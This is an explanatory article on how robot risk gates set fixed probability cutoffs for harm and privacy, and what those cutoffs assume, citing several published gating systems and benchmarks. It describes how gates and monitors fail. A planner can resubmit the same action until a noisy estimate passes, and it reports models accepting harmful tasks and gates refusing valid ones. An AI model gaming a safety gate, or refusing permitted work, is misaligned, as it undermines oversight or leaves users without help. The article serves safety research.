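# Fixed probability cutoffs for robot actions: how limits on human-safety and privacy harm are set and what they assume

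## What a risk gate on a robot does

A risk gate is a check between the program that plans a robot's actions and the motors that carry them out. It compares the estimated probability that each proposed action will harm someone with a fixed cutoff, then lets the action run, blocks it or refers it to a person. Interest in such checks has grown as robot builders have begun to plan with foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data that can turn a spoken request into a sequence of movements. A factory arm repeats motions that an engineer examined in advance, but a household robot told to tidy the living room composes its plan on the spot, so no engineer has seen the plan before it reaches the gate.

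In this invented example, a home robot has a gate with a cutoff of ten percent, which is chosen for illustration and is not an industry standard. The robot's planner proposes three actions in one afternoon, and the gate treats them as follows.

| Proposed action | Harm event | Estimated probability | Result at a ten percent cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry hot tea past a toddler | The toddler suffers a burn | 9% | Runs |
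| Pass a cushion to someone on the sofa | The cushion bumps the person, harmlessly | 12% | Blocked |
| Enter a bedroom with the camera on to fetch a charger | The camera records someone undressed | 8% | Runs |

Most people would probably reverse all three decisions, but the gate worked as designed. It only checks whether each estimate is below ten, and nine and eight are, while twelve is not. Whoever set up the estimator chose to count a harmless bump as a harm event, and whoever set the cutoff applied the same number to a bump and a burn.

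### From proposal to movement

The planner first receives the request and a description of the scene, usually from cameras, and proposes an action such as "carry the mug from the counter to the table along this path". Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue that the action should be checked outside the planner, by a monitoring layer that assesses risk and an intervention layer that can block the action. They want the monitor to share no parameters or training objectives with the planner, so that an error in one does not automatically become an error in the other.

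The estimator then takes the situation and the action together and returns a number. It needs both because the tea trip is less risky when the toddler is asleep upstairs. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) gives the example of an empty cup and a full one, which call for different motions near electronics. In *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026), a robot arm carries a cup of water above a laptop, and a shelf between the two lowers the risk.

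The gate then compares the number with the cutoff. Write *s* for the situation, *a* for the action and *c* for the cutoff, here 0.10:

$$\text{run } a \text{ in } s \text{ only if } \hat{P}(\text{harm} \mid s, a) \le c$$

The vertical bar means "given", and the hat over the P marks an estimate. The gate has no access to the true probability, so it will pass a dangerous action whenever the estimate is low enough. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that may refuse orders, includes almost exactly this rule as one of its simple reference policies. Under that policy, the robot refuses whenever estimated risk exceeds a fixed threshold and ignores signals about the user's mood or trust. Another policy in the same benchmark uses a threshold that changes. Fixing the cutoff is therefore a design choice, and its appeal is that anyone can state the rule in one line and check whether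 the robot followed it.

The gate lets an action run if its estimated probability of harm is at or below the cutoff. If the estimate is higher, the simplest gate blocks the action and does nothing else, but designers have other options.

The robot can ask a person. In the tea case, it might ask a parent to pick up the toddler first, which would change the situation and therefore the risk estimate. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) makes asking a separate outcome of the gate, between executing and refusing. After the person replies, the gate can only execute or refuse. But in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) warn that a robot that defers too readily can overwhelm its operators and slow everything down, making it much less useful.

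The gate can also send the action back for replanning. The planner might route the tea behind the sofa, or propose switching the camera off at the bedroom door, and the estimator then assesses the new proposal from scratch. If the planner keeps resubmitting the same action and the estimates vary slightly between calls, the estimator will eventually rate an action with a 12 percent risk at 9 percent, which could get it approved. In LEASH, a gating system by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), the planner's instructions forbid repeating an unchanged proposal to seek approval.

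The robot can also stop, but stopping is not always safe. Kim and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan from stove to counter when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children rejects the plan, and the robot freezes mid-motion, still holding the pan. They would prefer the robot to slow down, widen its clearance from 0.3 metres to 1.0 metre because of the heat, and put the pan down farther away.

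### Hazard, harm and risk in the machinery standards

Machine designers have an established vocabulary for harm and its causes, and descriptions of risk gates use some of it loosely. The main source is ISO 12100, the basic machinery-safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization, which defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health" and a hazard as a "potential source of harm" (ISO, 2010). A hazardous situation is one in which a person is exposed to at least one hazard, and a hazardous event is one that can cause harm. In the example, the hot tea is the hazard, the toddler being within reach of a spill is the hazardous situation, the spill is the hazardous event, and the burn is the harm.

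Risk, in the standard, is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens. According to Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022), it runs from a slight scratch to amputation or death and should also reflect how many people the hazard could reach. The same article lists what goes into the probability half under ISO 12100: people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The tea's nine percent could break down along those lines. Suppose the toddler is within reach on 90 percent of such trips, the robot spills on 20 percent of those, and half of those spills burn the child before anyone can prevent it. Then 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09. (These figures are as invented as the rest of the example.)

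The standard defines risk by both probability and severity, but the formula above for a risk gate's number includes only probability. This is why the results for the tea and the cushion were reversed.

The standard's definition of harm is too narrow for a household robot. It leaves out property, so a phone dropped in water does not count. Nor does a recording of someone undressed, which is not a physical injury or, on an ordinary reading, damage to health. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) draws on ISO 12100 and the related ISO 13482, but had to widen the categories for its own gate and lists invasion of privacy among psychological hazards. A draft revision of ISO 12100, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the definitions of harm, hazard and risk, but adds a note that the same assessment process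 can work equally well for other kinds of damage, such as damage to property. It also defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", which no estimator can supply. The revision was still a draft in the summer of 2026. The German standards body's entry for it, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), gave 14 September as the end of public comment.

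ISO 12100 is written for a designer who assesses a machine before anyone uses it, with accident records and drawings available. Even then, ISO says that in many applications "only qualitative risk estimation will be possible" because useful data are scarce. A risk gate, by contrast, needs a number for every action, within the short time a person will wait for the robot to act. ISO also cautions designers not to take a lack of past accidents as a sign of low risk, and this applies at least as strongly to a new robot.

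### Probabilities, rates and scores

A cutoff of ten percent only makes sense against a probability, and two other kinds of number can easily end up in its place.

A rate has a unit, such as burns per hour of operation, and unlike a probability it can be greater than one. The nine percent in the tea example is a probability for a single trip. Converting between the two requires a duration. If events occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of at least one in a time *t* is 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>. At 0.1 burns per hour, the probability of at least one burn during a thirty-second trip is about 0.08 percent. A programmer who entered 0.1 into the gate as a probability would overstate the danger of that trip by a factor of 120.

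The other is a risk score, a number that ranks actions by danger, often on a scale from 0 to 1, but doesn't measure how often they cause harm. Suppose a program scores the tea 0.30, the cushion 0.35 and the camera 0.28. A cutoff of 0.10 blocks all three. Squaring every score keeps the ranking the same and adds no information about the robot or the house, but the scores become 0.09, about 0.12 and about 0.08, so the tea and the camera pass. Which actions the cutoff blocks therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. A probability can be tested against outcomes, because about one in ten of all the actions rated ten percent should cause harm. Engineers call that agreement calibration. Derner compares earlier robot gates and finds none that acts on a calibrated probability. LEASH, for example, compares its cutoffs with a safety score between 0 and 1, where a higher number means a safer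 action.

### Why physical limits were not enough

Robots had safety limits long before anyone set probability cutoffs for their actions. ISO 12100 describes a limiting device as one that keeps a machine from exceeding a designed limit on, for instance, space or pressure. For industrial robot cells, iTeh Standards' *Robotics*, a summary of ISO 10218-2, covers topics including speed limits, minimum separation distances, restricted spaces and emergency stops. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, notes that the standard now includes the earlier specification for robots that work alongside people, with its methods for monitoring speed and separation and for limiting power and force.

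Unlike a risk gate, a force limit compares a measured force with a maximum on every movement, without forecasting whether a person will get hurt. Engineers considered injury earlier, when they chose the maximum. The distinction is not always sharp. The operating constraints listed in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) include payload and workspace, which a robot can check against a number, but also a ban on handling fragile objects, which it has to judge by looking.

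In the example, a force limit would deal with the cushion by making the bump harmless, so the action could go ahead. It would help much less with the tea, because a robot can move slowly, keep its distance from people and still tip a mug. It would not reduce the risk from the camera.

Roboticists call such hazards semantic because recognising them depends on knowing what things are and what they are for. Traditional robot safety, as Sinha and colleagues describe it, means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a defined set of unsafe physical states. This supports strong mathematical guarantees if someone can specify the set. In a typical counterexample from Zhu and colleagues, a robot follows a collision-free path that ends with an electronic device in water. Every position along the path is permissible, and the hazard arises because the object is a phone and the bowl is full. Sinha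 and colleagues also cite handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater.

One response is an absolute prohibition, which forbids a kind of action regardless of the probability of harm. Under a rule of "never enter a bedroom with the camera on", the eight percent estimate is irrelevant. The safety policy in LEASH contains hard constraints that even the user's approval cannot override, and the gate by Obi and colleagues rejects any severe hazard that no precaution can prevent, such as a command to throw a knife at someone. Such rules suit harms that nobody would accept in exchange for having a charger fetched. However, the robot still has to recognize that the room is a bedroom, and the rule keeps it out even when the room is empty.

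The larger difficulty is the length of the list. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to enumerate the semantic constraints of an ordinary home, and a rule cannot protect anyone from a hazard its author did not foresee. A model with broad knowledge of kitchens, children and electronics can at least estimate the risk of a combination no one wrote down, which is the case for adding an estimated-risk check to the limits and rules. Kim and colleagues also keep the physical layer. They argue that a movement filter cannot tell when the context makes handing over a knife dangerous, and that a model that reasons about context reacts too slowly to prevent a collision.

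They acknowledge a weakness in their proposal. When the monitor is itself a foundation model, it may have learned from much the same data as the planner, so the two may make the same mistakes. For example, if the planner mistakes a full bowl for an empty one, the monitor may do the same and estimate the risk of harm at two percent.

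## Gates in published robot systems and where their cutoffs came from

Whether a gate protects anyone depends on what its number measures, which program produces that number, and why its builders chose the cutoff. Builders of robot gates usually describe the measure and the program at length, but explain the cutoff in one line or not at all. No system described below limits the probability of injury or of a privacy breach to ten percent, so the figure in the tea example is only an illustration.

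### Three cutoffs on a safety score

LEASH, the gating system by Zhu and colleagues, places three gates between a planner and a robot arm. The task gate reads the user's instruction and the current camera images before planning starts. The action gate reviews each step the planner proposes. The commit gate interrupts a long movement just before the gripper opens or the robot pours, because a release that looked safe at the start may have become unsafe by then.

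Each gate sends the images, the robot's state and 13 written safety rules to a decision model, which quickly answers a fixed question with a score instead of writing text. The default model was Jev, and the researchers also tried OpenAI's Decisions API. They first used a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Luna, which took about 20 seconds per call on tasks that needed ten or more calls.

A step goes ahead only if its safety score, where higher means safer, exceeds the cutoff. The cutoff is 0.5 for the task and action gates and 0.3 for the commit gate, so the loosest cutoff applies to the operations that the robot cannot undo. Zhu and colleagues list these numbers among the settings in their supplement and give no reason for any of them. The commit cutoff may be lower because the task and the movement have already passed two gates by that point, and a refusal leaves the arm holding a cup in mid-air.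 But a stricter cutoff is just as easy to defend, since letting go of a phone above a bowl of water is the step that most needs scrutiny.

The meaning of a 0.5 cutoff also depends on the model that produces the score. The supplement lists one set of cutoffs, yet the task gate blocked about 52 percent of unsafe goals when Jev supplied the scores and about 20 percent when the Decisions API did. Some of that difference may arise because Jev is better at identifying unsafe goals. Either way, changing the model can change how much the gate blocks, even if the cutoff stays the same.

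### Harm with and without the gates

Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on RoboRisk, their own benchmark of 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks for a physical arm. They count carrying a drink over a laptop as harm even if nothing spills, and picking up an object that is hazardous for the task as harm even if the robot then stops. The planners were foundation models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Each ran every simulated task three times (276 runs per planner) and every physical task once.

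| Planner | Simulated harm rate, without LEASH | With LEASH | Physical harm rate, without LEASH | With LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0.00% | 15.38% | 0.00% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 38.46% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 15.38% | 0.00% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not run | not run | 23.08% | 0.00% |
| Grok 4.7 | not run | not run | 76.92% | 38.46% |

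Each physical column is based on 13 runs, so GPT-6 Astra's fall from 15.38 percent to zero is a change from two harmful runs to none. If the runs are independent, no harm in 13 is still compatible with a true harm rate of about 20 percent, at 95 percent confidence. No harm in 276 simulated runs would put the rate at about one percent or less, but the 92 tasks are variations on 19 scenes, so those runs are not fully independent. Two of the physical tasks required the arm to work close to a mannequin's hand, which stood in for a person's. No planner completed either task safely, and most never started the movement.

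The weaker planners still caused harm, GPT-6 Luna in about one in eight simulated runs and Grok 4.7 in five of its 13 physical runs. Some of this harm came from unstable motion, as when Grok 4.7 struck the tabletop and the wrist camera. A gate that checks whether an action makes sense is unlikely to catch such failures, whatever its cutoff.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the gates, because LEASH also gives the planner the 13 safety rules that the gates use, while the planners in the comparison runs received no rules. Zhu and colleagues considered it too expensive to remove the components one by one. In their logs, Jev's task gate let through about half of the unsafe goals, and the planners, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, refused those themselves. The researchers conclude that the planner is responsible for most of the system's safety.

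With GPT-6 Astra as planner, the action gate scored 99.95 percent for accuracy, but this is only the share of approved steps that turned out to be safe. Denied steps never run, so nobody can observe what they would have done. A careful planner therefore raises the score whatever the gate does. With GPT-6 Luna as planner, between 25 and 33 unsafe actions got past the action gate, depending on which decision model supplied the scores. The score also doesn't measure needless refusals. These may have affected GPT-6 Astra's rate of safe completion, which rose slightly overall but fell from 66.67 to 48.89 percent on tasks that spanned several rounds of instructions.

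The researchers knew the right answers for the task gate in advance. Jev scored 81.20 percent in simulation. A gate that approved every goal would have scored about 62 percent, based on the benchmark's task list, because most goals are acceptable. On the physical robot, Jev scored 73.33 percent with one planner and 66.67 percent with another, while approving every goal would have scored 66.67 percent. Zhu and colleagues suspect that poorer images from their depth cameras lowered the scores on the physical robot.

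### Cutoffs on weighted sums

Some builders combine several scores before they apply a cutoff. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026) does this for a home robot that receives spoken directions. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, rates each instruction from 0 to 1 for three possible problems. Ambiguity is high for "go to the chair" in a home with several chairs. Hallucination, as the paper uses the term, is high when the instruction mentions something the home does not contain, such as a piano. Semantic conflict is high when the parts exist but do not fit together, as with a refrigerator in a bedroom.

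"Risk" here means the risk of misunderstanding an instruction, not the risk of injury. In a home with one mug of tea and one table, "take the tea to the table" would score close to zero on all three counts even if a toddler were standing in the way.

The gate adds up the ratings for ambiguity, hallucination and conflict:

$$R = 0.30\,s_a + 0.40\,s_h + 0.30\,s_c$$

The robot carries out the instruction if *R* is at most 0.30, asks for clarification if *R* is between 0.30 and 0.70, and refuses if *R* is above 0.70. Sobczak and colleagues give hallucination the largest weight because a robot heading for something that does not exist cannot recover without a new plan. They chose the weights by trial on a small validation set. They give no derivation for the cutoffs, which are defaults that users may adjust.

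A weighted sum can hide a serious problem when the other ratings are low. In the researchers' example, an instruction rated 0.9 for hallucination and zero for the other two ratings scores 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the robot would ask for clarification about an object that is not there. To prevent this, they added a ceiling for each rating, which the gate checks before the sum. The gate refuses the instruction if hallucination exceeds 0.80 or conflict exceeds 0.85, and it asks for clarification if ambiguity exceeds 0.40.

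The ceilings correct that example but not similar ones. An instruction rated 0.75 for hallucination and zero otherwise has a sum of 0.30, so the robot carries it out. It also carries out an instruction rated 0.85 for conflict alone, which has a sum of about 0.26. With the default settings, the ceilings also make the upper cutoff of 0.70 redundant. Any instruction that passes them has ratings of at most 0.40, 0.80 and 0.85, so its sum is at most 0.12 + 0.32 + 0.255 = 0.695. Every refusal by the gate therefore comes from a ceiling, and raising the upper cutoff would not make the robot more permissive.

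Sobczak and colleagues tested the gate on TRUST-NAV, their set of 206 written instructions for one simulated apartment. As they had hoped, it did best on ambiguous and contradictory instructions. With the gate, the robot asked about 87.80 percent of the ambiguous instructions, compared with 78.05 percent for a plain language-model planner and 58.54 percent for a planner that could query the map but had no gate. It refused 96.67 percent of the contradictory ones, compared with 86.67 percent for both of the others. For objects that did not exist, the map-querying planner did better, at 92.50 percent compared with 82.50 percent with the gate.

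The gated robot failed to act on 17 of the 61 valid multi-step instructions, while the ungated planner failed to act on four. Over all 206 instructions, the gated robot chose correctly 83.98 percent of the time and the ungated planner 84.95 percent. Whether the gate is worth having therefore depends on how much worse a wrong trip is than a needless question, and neither the weights nor the cutoffs reflect that difference.

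A second weighted score starts from a probability and then mixes other things into it. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, describe a gate for a robot arm that reads only the text of the task. DistilBERT, a small language model, estimates the probability that the task is unethical, after training on ETHICS, a dataset of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable acts. The gate then computes

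$$R_e = 0.6\,p_{\text{unsafe}} + 0.2\,(1 - \max p) + 0.2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The second term grows as the model's verdict becomes less certain. The third is the variance of the probabilities assigned to "acceptable" and "unacceptable". If *R*<sub>e</sub> reaches the cutoff, the arm moves to a safe pose. The paper describes the weights as "empirically set" and does not give the cutoff's value.

The resulting score is no longer a probability. With two classes, the variance is largest when the model is certain, so the third term rises as the second falls, and a task scores above zero even when the model is sure it is fine. Scores in the experiment ran from roughly 0.12 to 0.67, so a cutoff of 0.10 would have stopped every task and a cutoff of 0.70 would have stopped none.

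The underlying classifier was also weak, with an accuracy of about 73 percent. It passed 419 of 1,285 unacceptable cases, about a third, and flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones. During training, its error on new examples rose from about 0.55 to 1.75 while its error on familiar ones fell towards zero, as happens when a model memorises its training data. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut acknowledge the overfitting but call the behaviour consistent with a conservative safety filter. That is hard to accept, because the classifier missed a larger share of the unacceptable cases than it wrongly flagged of the acceptable ones.

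### A cutoff of one half in simulation

The fixed-cutoff policy in *When Robots Say No* comes closest to the rule in the tea example. In that benchmark, a simulated person gives commands, each with a risk between 0 and 1, and the robot sees the risk with random noise added. The default cutoff is 0.5. The researchers tuned the thresholds of their simple policies on a small set of vignettes, short written scenes from a study in which 54 people rated how robots responded to risky requests. If the cutoff is read as a probability, 0.5 lets the robot do anything that is more likely than not to turn out well, so the tea, at nine percent, would pass.

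With a fixed cutoff of 0.5, 25.8 percent of risky commands over 100 simulated episodes led to the robot obeying and a safety violation. The rate was 70.2 percent for a robot that always obeyed and 0.5 percent for one that learned its policy by trial and error. The learned policy also refused more often, 19.2 times per episode against 10.6 for the fixed cutoff, and a smaller share of its refusals were justified (78 percent against 91). A lower fixed cutoff would also have refused more often. The 0.5 cutoff was too lax for that simulator, but the published comparison includes no other fixed cutoff, so it leaves open how well a stricter one would have done. Adjusting the cutoff to the simulated person's trust and mood did not improve safety (25.9 percent), although it left the person trusting the robot more.

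### Gates with no probability

SafeGate, the system by Obi and colleagues, never estimates how likely a harm is. A language model, GPT-4o in the tests, lists the hazards in a command and labels each one with a severity, from negligible to critical, and with whether a precaution could prevent it. The gate then works through a list of rules in order and stops at the first that applies:

1. Reject if any hazard of high or critical severity is unpreventable.
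2. Ask if it is unknown whether such a hazard can be prevented.
3. Hold the command if a hazard has no match in the library of known precautions, until the user adds one.
4. Ask if a fact that is critical to the decision is missing.
5. Ask if a critical hazard is itself uncertain.
6. Otherwise authorise, and turn the precautions into conditions that the plan must meet.

SafeGate still has a cutoff, the severity level "high", which is a default setting. But its rules would probably handle the running example better than a flat ten percent cutoff. A bump from a cushion is negligible, so SafeGate allows the cushion task. A burn is severe but preventable, so it allows the tea task only with a condition, such as keeping away from the child. Its weakness is the reverse of the one in the tea example, because it treats a burn that happens once in a million trips the same as one that happens every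 other trip.

On the team's own benchmark of 230 written commands, SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands and 92.8 percent of the safe ones. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each asked directly for a verdict, also accepted none of the unsafe commands, but GPT-4o accepted only 51.8 percent of the safe ones and Gemini only 12.0 percent. SafeGate's rules therefore reduced needless refusals but caught no unsafe commands that the plain models missed. Two earlier systems that check commands against constraints, SELP and RoboGuard, accepted 26 percent and 39 percent of the unsafe commands, respectively.

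SafeGate did less well on ambiguous commands. It asked for clarification on 28.3 percent of them, while GPT-4o alone did so on 91.3 percent. Obi and colleagues present this as selectivity, since the gate settled some of these cases by its own reasoning, but under the benchmark's labels it should have asked every time.

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, judge the whole model instead of single actions, and by a much stricter standard. A language model fails if it rates even one harmful task as acceptable or feasible, or even one impossible task as feasible. They justify this limit of zero by comparison with aircraft testing. If a critical part fails in a handful of early tests, engineers assume it is unsafe until someone has found the cause and shown that the fix works. The researchers want robots that accept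 any spoken request to be treated the same way.

The researchers tested four chatbots that were available in December 2023, and all four failed all three tests. In one test, which included 31 harmful tasks, HuggingChat rated ten as acceptable, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one. All four accepted taking away a disabled person's mobility aid. Those models are long out of date, but the results show how much the standard matters, because Copilot and Gemini would have passed that test if the researchers had tolerated errors on up to ten percent of harmful tasks. ChatGPT and HuggingChat also accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes, although both rejected the same kind of act when the prompt called it sexual predation.

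A zero-failure standard is easy to state and defend, but a model can meet it by refusing everything, because the researchers count needless refusals as safe. A model can also meet it by luck if the list of tests is short. Azeem and colleagues recognise this when they say that zero failures would not show a deployed system to be safe. GPT-6.1 Sol with LEASH was harmful in four of 276 simulated runs, so it would fail the standard, as would three of the other planners in the LEASH tests.

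### Where the numbers came from

CATWAY is the only one of these robot gates whose cutoffs follow entirely from the penalties assigned to mistakes. Derner sets a penalty for each combination of the robot's response and the true nature of the instruction. Carrying out an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 20, refusing a clear one has a penalty of 4, and asking about a clear one has a penalty of 1. When the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, his penalties imply that the robot should act only if the probability of "clear" is above 18/19, which leaves at most about a 5% chance of "unsafe". An instruction counts as unsafe if it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone not entitled to give it, whether or not it would lead to an injury. Derner says the penalties express a preference and are not estimates, but a reader who disagrees with the cutoff can see which penalty to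 dispute.

The gate executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in his tests, which used only text and no robot. He also found that a strict cutoff can block every clear instruction when the probability comes from asking the model the same question ten times and counting the answers. The ten answers are often unanimous, and every unanimous "clear" is converted to the same probability. For two of the six model set-ups, that probability was below the cutoff derived from the costs, so a gate using the vote alone carried out no clear instructions. CATWAY avoids this by combining the vote with graded ratings.

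Another way to set a cutoff is to decide how many false alarms are tolerable. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) reports tests of guards, programs that score an instruction for harmfulness before a robot acts on it. Each guard's cutoff was set by how many of 71 harmless robot instructions it would flag. With one or two flagged, between 50 and 90 percent of the runs in which harm was only implied got through, depending on the guard. With seven flagged, the range fell to between 13 and 62 percent, but some guards also stopped up to 13 of 51 harmless control instructions. Seven out of 71 is 9.9 percent, the closest figure to a ten percent cutoff in any of this work, but it is the share of harmless instructions blocked and puts no limit on harm.

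Outside robotics, *CORA* (2026) describes a gate for software agents that operate phone apps. The gate fits its cutoff to data to control the average harm that gets through. Kim and colleagues' design has one gate for plans and another for movements. They describe blocking above "acceptable thresholds" but don't give a value.

| System | What the cutoff applies to | Cutoff | Stated origin |
|---|---|---|---|
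| LEASH | Safety score from a decision model | 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 | None |
| Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding | Weighted sum of three ratings | 0.30 and 0.70, plus ceilings | None for the cutoffs; weights chosen on a small validation set |
| Ethical governor | Probability mixed with two measures of spread | Not stated | None |
| Disobedience benchmark's fixed policy | Simulated risk with noise added | 0.5 by default | Tuned on a small set of vignettes |
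| SafeGate | Severity label | "High" | Default setting |
| Azeem and colleagues' criterion | Number of wrong approvals | Zero | Analogy with aircraft testing |
| CATWAY | Calibrated probability of each kind of instruction | 18/19 for clear against unsafe | Stated costs of errors |
| Guards on robot instructions | Harmfulness score | Varies by guard | Chosen false-alarm rate |

Only two of the eight cutoffs apply to something like a probability, and one of those is used in a simulator that gives the robot a noisy copy of the right answer. Four apply to scores. Three of the eight come with an argument that an outsider could dispute: the costs in CATWAY, the aircraft analogy and the false-alarm rate. A fourth was tuned on vignettes, which at least ties it to data. Derner's survey of eleven earlier gates, for robots and for software agents, found a similar pattern. He finds none that derives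 all of its cutoffs from the cost of errors, and four that do so in part.

LEASH may well work with a cutoff of 0.5, but good test results don't make up for the lack of a reason for choosing it. The published results cover only one set of cutoffs, so readers can't tell whether 0.4 would have let more harm through or 0.6 would have stopped the robot from finishing its work.

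## Which event the percentage describes, and over what period

A cutoff can have a sound reason behind it and still limit the wrong thing, because "ten percent risk of harm" is an incomplete description. It leaves open which harm, to whom, over what period and compared with what alternative. In the tea example, a different answer to any of these can change the decision even though the robot, the mug and the toddler stay the same. (The household figures below are invented, like the original nine percent.)

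If the nine percent covers only burns that need a doctor, the probability of any burn at all might be 20 percent, and a gate that counted every burn would block the trip. One remedy is to give each kind of failure its own limit. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, do this for a small automated aircraft on a sightseeing flight. Their planner allows up to a ten percent chance of missing the scenic area, and the same for missing the right runway. The limit for entering a no-fly zone, which they treat as the passenger-safety risk, is 0.01 percent.

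The nine percent is also only the toddler's chance of a burn. Suppose the parent on the sofa has a three percent chance of a burn on the same trip. The chance that somebody gets burned is 12 percent if a trip never burns both of them, 11.7 percent if the two burns are independent, and nine percent if the parent gets burned only when the toddler does. A gate based on the chance that anyone in the room gets burned would block the trip in the first two cases and allow it in the last.

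The nine percent is the risk of a burn over a whole 30-second trip, or about 0.3 percent per second if spread evenly. If the software checked each second separately against a ten percent cutoff, it could approve a trip with a 96 percent chance of a burn.

It matters what happens if the robot refuses, because the parent may then carry the tea to the sofa with the toddler on one arm, which could be more dangerous.

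### How permitted risks add up

If an action has probability *p* of causing harm, it does no harm with probability 1 − *p*. For *n* independent actions, where the outcome of one gives no information about the others, these probabilities multiply. The chance of at least one harm is therefore

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each action independently has a 10 percent chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is 65 percent after ten actions and 88 percent after twenty. If a robot carries tea once a day and each trip has a nine percent chance of causing a burn, the chance of at least one burn within a week is 48 percent.

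Those figures describe the worst case the gate permits, and most permitted actions carry a risk far below the cap. A robot might perform 50 actions in a day. Of these, 48 are tasks like folding towels, each with a one in 100,000 chance of harm, and two are tea trips. The chance of harm that day is about 17 percent, nearly all of it from the tea trips.

How reassuring this is depends on the planner. One that searches for the most efficient plan within a risk limit tends to use up the risk the limit allows. When Ono and colleagues allowed a simulated vehicle collision risks of 10, 0.1 and 0.001 percent, it produced plans with risks of 9.53, 0.0964 and 0.00095 percent. If a household planner learned to finish chores quickly under a ten percent limit, actions with a nine percent risk might become common.

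The formula also assumes that the risks of separate actions are independent, which is often untrue in practice. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi, 2023) contrasts several cases. Falling debris can hit a robot at any moment, so every moment adds new risk. A boat in mined water takes on new risk only when it enters water it hasn't already crossed. A pillar whose exact position is unknown doesn't move, so a robot that has passed it safely can repeat the same path at no extra risk.

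Tea trips could resemble the debris or the pillar. If burns depend on what the toddler happens to do, each trip carries a separate nine percent risk. If the nine percent instead reflects doubt about whether the gripper can hold this mug at all, the chance of at least one burn in ten trips is still nine percent, but if the gripper can't hold it, every trip ends in a burn. The expected number of burns in ten trips is 0.9 either way. In general, when ten actions each have a ten percent chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm can range from ten percent, if they all fail together, to 100 percent, if exactly one of the ten is bound to fail and each is equally likely to be the one.

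A gate that checks each action separately does not limit the total risk across a series of actions. This is a known problem in shielding, a technique in which a program uses a model of the robot's surroundings to compute how likely each action is to lead to a bad state, and blocks the riskier ones. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three successive 10 percent risks combine to a total risk of 27.1 percent. Many shields keep no record of earlier risks, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this keeps the computation manageable.

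Adding a memory helps, but only up to a point. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can guarantee a limit on total risk and also never interfere with a safe planner. Their proof can be restated with two rooms. A robot ends up in the kitchen or the hallway with equal probability, each room offers one action that is certain to cause harm, and the overall limit is 50 percent. A planner that would take the harmful action in only one of the rooms causes harm half the time, which is within the limit. A planner that would take it in both causes harm every time. When the robot is in the kitchen, the shield has no evidence of what the planner would have done in the hallway, so it must either interfere with some acceptable planners or let the unacceptable one exceed the limit.

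Heck and colleagues therefore offer compromises. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour in the situations that did not arise, and steps in only when the risk already taken exceeds the budget. It never blocks a safe planner, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour in those situations and keeps the total within the limit. In their experiments, however, it was no more permissive than a shield that allows only the safest actions.

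### Working back from a budget

A designer who wants to limit total harm can set a limit on the total first, then work out the limit for each action. Engineers call a limit of this kind a chance constraint, which requires the probability of a bad event to stay below a set number. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for costs that vary in size. However, the same constraint can be written as a limit on value at risk, a measure used in finance.

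The simplest way to divide a total is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

$$P(H_1 \text{ or } H_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } H_n) \le P(H_1) + P(H_2) + \dots + P(H_n)$$

The chance that at least one action causes harm is never more than the sum of the chances for each action. This is true however the events depend on one another, because overlap only makes the sum too large. Suppose a household accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm per day from a robot that performs 50 actions. Dividing that limit equally allows each action a chance of 0.001 ÷ 50 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000, which is 5,000 times stricter than a ten percent cutoff. Assuming the events are independent would relax the limit only to about 1 in 49,975.

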